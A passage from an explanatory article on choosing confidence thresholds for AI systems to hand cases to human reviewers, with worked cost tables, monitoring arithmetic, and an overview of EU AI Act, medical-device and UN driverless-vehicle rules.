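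The margin also affects how many cases a system can keep. Suppose reviewers are right on 90% of all cases, including the ones handed to them, and the system is right on 85% of the cases it keeps. The system can match the reviewers' 90% only by handing off every case. With a margin of two points, it could keep 40% of the cases.

For driving, the usual measure is the crash rate, and the result depends on which human drivers the comparison includes. Suppose drunk or distracted people drive 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as careful drivers, who drive the rest. The average crash rate is then 45% higher than the careful drivers' rate, so a car that crashes 20% less often than average still crashes 16% more often than a careful driver. Waymo's reported 90% reduction in serious-injury crashes is large enough that it would still be a reduction after a change of benchmark like this.

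The human benchmark describes what patients and passengers would otherwise get, so rejecting a system that clearly beats it, while waiting for a better one, leaves more people harmed in the meantime. The benchmark can still be criticised as too low, because people may reasonably want a machine to do better than a tired doctor or an average driver. A stronger criticism is that a system might match doctors on average while doing worse for some patients, such as those on dialysis, so the comparison has to cover the important groups separately.

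### Lowest cost above a floor

Chatrath and colleagues' READY framework searches a set of possible handoff rules, discards those that fall short of a required success rate, and chooses the remaining rule with the lowest cost. If no rule meets the requirement, the agent does not qualify for use with any of them.

The table applies this idea to 1,000 cases from the worked example. It expresses all costs in reviews.

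| Rule | Hand-offs | Errors | Total if an error costs 10 reviews | Total if an error costs 100 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never hand off | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 90% threshold | 246 | 18 | 428 | 2,070 |
| 94.7% threshold (99% success) | 358 | 10 | 458 | 1,358 |
| 99% threshold | 694 | 1.3 | 707 | 823 |
| Always hand off | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If one error counts as much as ten reviews, a threshold of 90% gives the lowest combined total of errors and reviews, with a success rate of 98.2%. Requiring a success rate of at least 99% rules out that threshold and raises the total by the equivalent of 30 reviews. If one error counts as much as 100 reviews, the threshold with the lowest total already gives a success rate of 99.87%, so the requirement changes nothing.

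The choice of threshold depends on which costs the operator includes. In READY, the operating cost includes running the agent and paying for human oversight. If the operator counts nothing else, the cheapest rule is usually the one with the fewest hand-offs, and its success rate will be close to the floor. In the table, that is the 94.7% threshold. If an error costs as much as 100 reviews, this choice is worse than handing off every case. The floor limits the damage from leaving out the cost of errors only if it is high enough.

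The floor is also a declared target and needs the same justification as any other. It stops an operator from accepting more failures whenever reviewers become more expensive, while the cost calculation shows when it would be worth going above the minimum.

### When some errors are worse than others

A single threshold on the probability of being right treats all errors alike. In the kidney audit, a false alarm might waste a clinician's afternoon, while a missed injury could leave a patient without treatment. Suppose a false alarm is as bad as ten extra human reviews and a missed injury is as bad as 200. By the cost-ratio rule, the system should hand off a "yes" verdict when its probability of being right is below 90%, and a "no" verdict when it is below 99.5%.

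A single threshold of 95% would be wrong for both verdicts. It would accept a "no" at 97%, although the expected loss from error is equivalent to six reviews, and hand off a "yes" at 92%, although the expected loss is only 0.8 reviews. Separate thresholds solve this, provided the operator also checks the scores separately for each verdict. In the clinical replay, the agents' confidence scores were the same for "yes" and "no" verdicts, but the "no" verdicts were right far less often.

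Separate thresholds are not enough if a few failures do most of the harm. For example, two systems might each fail on ten of 1,000 cases. In the first, every failure causes a loss equal to ten reviews. In the second, nine failures each cause a loss of one review and the tenth causes a loss of 91. Both systems have a 99% success rate and the same total loss. Chatrath and colleagues allow a limit on the worst losses, which can distinguish the two systems. One measure they could limit is conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst cases that make up a chosen share of all cases. Over the single worst case in 1,000, this average is ten reviews in the first system and 91 in the second, but over the worst ten it is ten reviews in both. The limit therefore works only if the chosen share is small enough, and a small share leaves very few observations for estimating the average. The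 worst 0.1% of 1,000 test cases is only one case.

#### Actions that nobody can undo

An operator can require a hand-off for irreversible actions, however confident the system is. If deleting the wrong database costs as much as 100,000 reviews, the cost-ratio rule sets the threshold at 99.999%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is that reliable would take about 300,000 test cases without a failure. An operator without such evidence has no good basis for letting the system act alone.

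The European Union's AI Act has a rule of this kind for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The hand-off rate for identifications that lead to action is therefore 100%. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and they make mistakes independently, 1% of false matches get past both. The share could be higher in practice, because the same poor photograph may mislead both people. The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

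Mandatory hand-offs work best when few types of action require them. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its permission prompts, and Anthropic thinks they did so at least partly by reflex. They could therefore easily overlook a prompt for a dangerous command among the routine ones.

### Defending the choice

Operators can defend a threshold with a safety margin and a test on cases not used to choose it, as in the clinical replay. The test is convincing only the first time, because an operator who keeps adjusting the rule and retesting it on the same cases may eventually get an unsafe version that passes by luck. If 20 unsafe versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% if the results are independent, and could be higher if they are not.

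Chatrath and colleagues propose recording the result in a "deployment profile" that lists the rule, whether it passed, the success rate and its statistical confidence, the amount of human work, the cost, and the assumptions behind them. The assumptions, especially the assumed review success rate, deserve as much attention as the result.

#### Monitoring

Once the system is in use, the operator has to keep checking a random sample of the cases the system handles alone. If 1% of those cases were wrong during testing, reviewers who check 500 a month should find about five errors. An alarm set at ten errors would go off by chance in about 3% of months. If the true error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about 54% of months, and the chance of missing the change for three months in a row would be 10%. Checking more cases would reveal the change sooner.

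The hand-off rate gives a faster warning because it needs no labels. If a system that normally hands off 20% of 400 daily cases starts handing off 30%, the cases or the scores have almost certainly changed. But the hand-off rate can't reveal errors that the system makes with high confidence, because they don't change it.

#### Recalibration

A new model, prompt, site or kind of case can invalidate the threshold. This happened when Salem and colleagues changed a prompt and when researchers connected Google's mammography system to working NHS sites. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju recommend measuring each model's escalation behaviour before deploying the model.

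The operator also needs a rule for the time between a change and the new calibration. It can keep using the old model, or hand off everything until it has enough labelled cases. A hospital that receives 400 records a day and sends them all to clinicians can label 1,000 in less than three days. If the clinicians check only 20 random records a day, labelling 1,000 will take 50 days, and for most of that time the hospital will not know whether the old threshold is still safe.

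### What the law requires

The AI Act has rules on human oversight and accuracy for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. These rules don't specify a success rate or a hand-off rate.

Article 14, on oversight, requires that people be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk and to how independently the system acts. Apart from the two-person rule for remote identification, the article does not require the system to hand off particular cases. A system that never handed off a case could comply if people could monitor it effectively and intervene.

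*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life. *Recital 74*, also published by the Commission, adds that what is appropriate depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The provider must declare the level and how it is measured in the instructions for use, so it has to choose a number. That number can describe the AI system alone. Neither text explicitly requires the provider to measure how often cases end correctly after a human has dealt with the hand-offs.

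Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after they go into use. Their providers have to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions. This could happen if a system learned from its own unchecked answers as well as from reviewers' corrections, because its high-confidence mistakes would then become training data.

Compliance with the oversight rule could mean very different things. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but only an experiment can show whether clinicians reject a wrong verdict.

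#### Delayed dates

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists medical devices in the second group and notes that the new dates are fixed, even if the standards are late again.

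Systems already on the market on those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Medical devices are already subject to other laws, such as the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a plan for future changes in advance, and such a plan could include how to recalibrate a threshold. Neither provision sets a general success rate.

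#### Driving rules

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management process, record safety data and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. The reported requirements include no crash rate and no limit on requests for remote help.

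WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month of the vote, but in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an official of the responsible UN working party gives January 2027. The forum added the same rules to two international agreements. Countries in the older one, from 1958, accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the newer one, which has no mutual recognition of approvals.

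*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may use other measures. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet meets this criterion would take about 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 20 miles per hour, the 127 million miles behind Waymo's crash statistics come to about six million hours. The criterion covers deaths from all causes within the system's operation, so manufacturers still have to work out how often their cars should ask for help.
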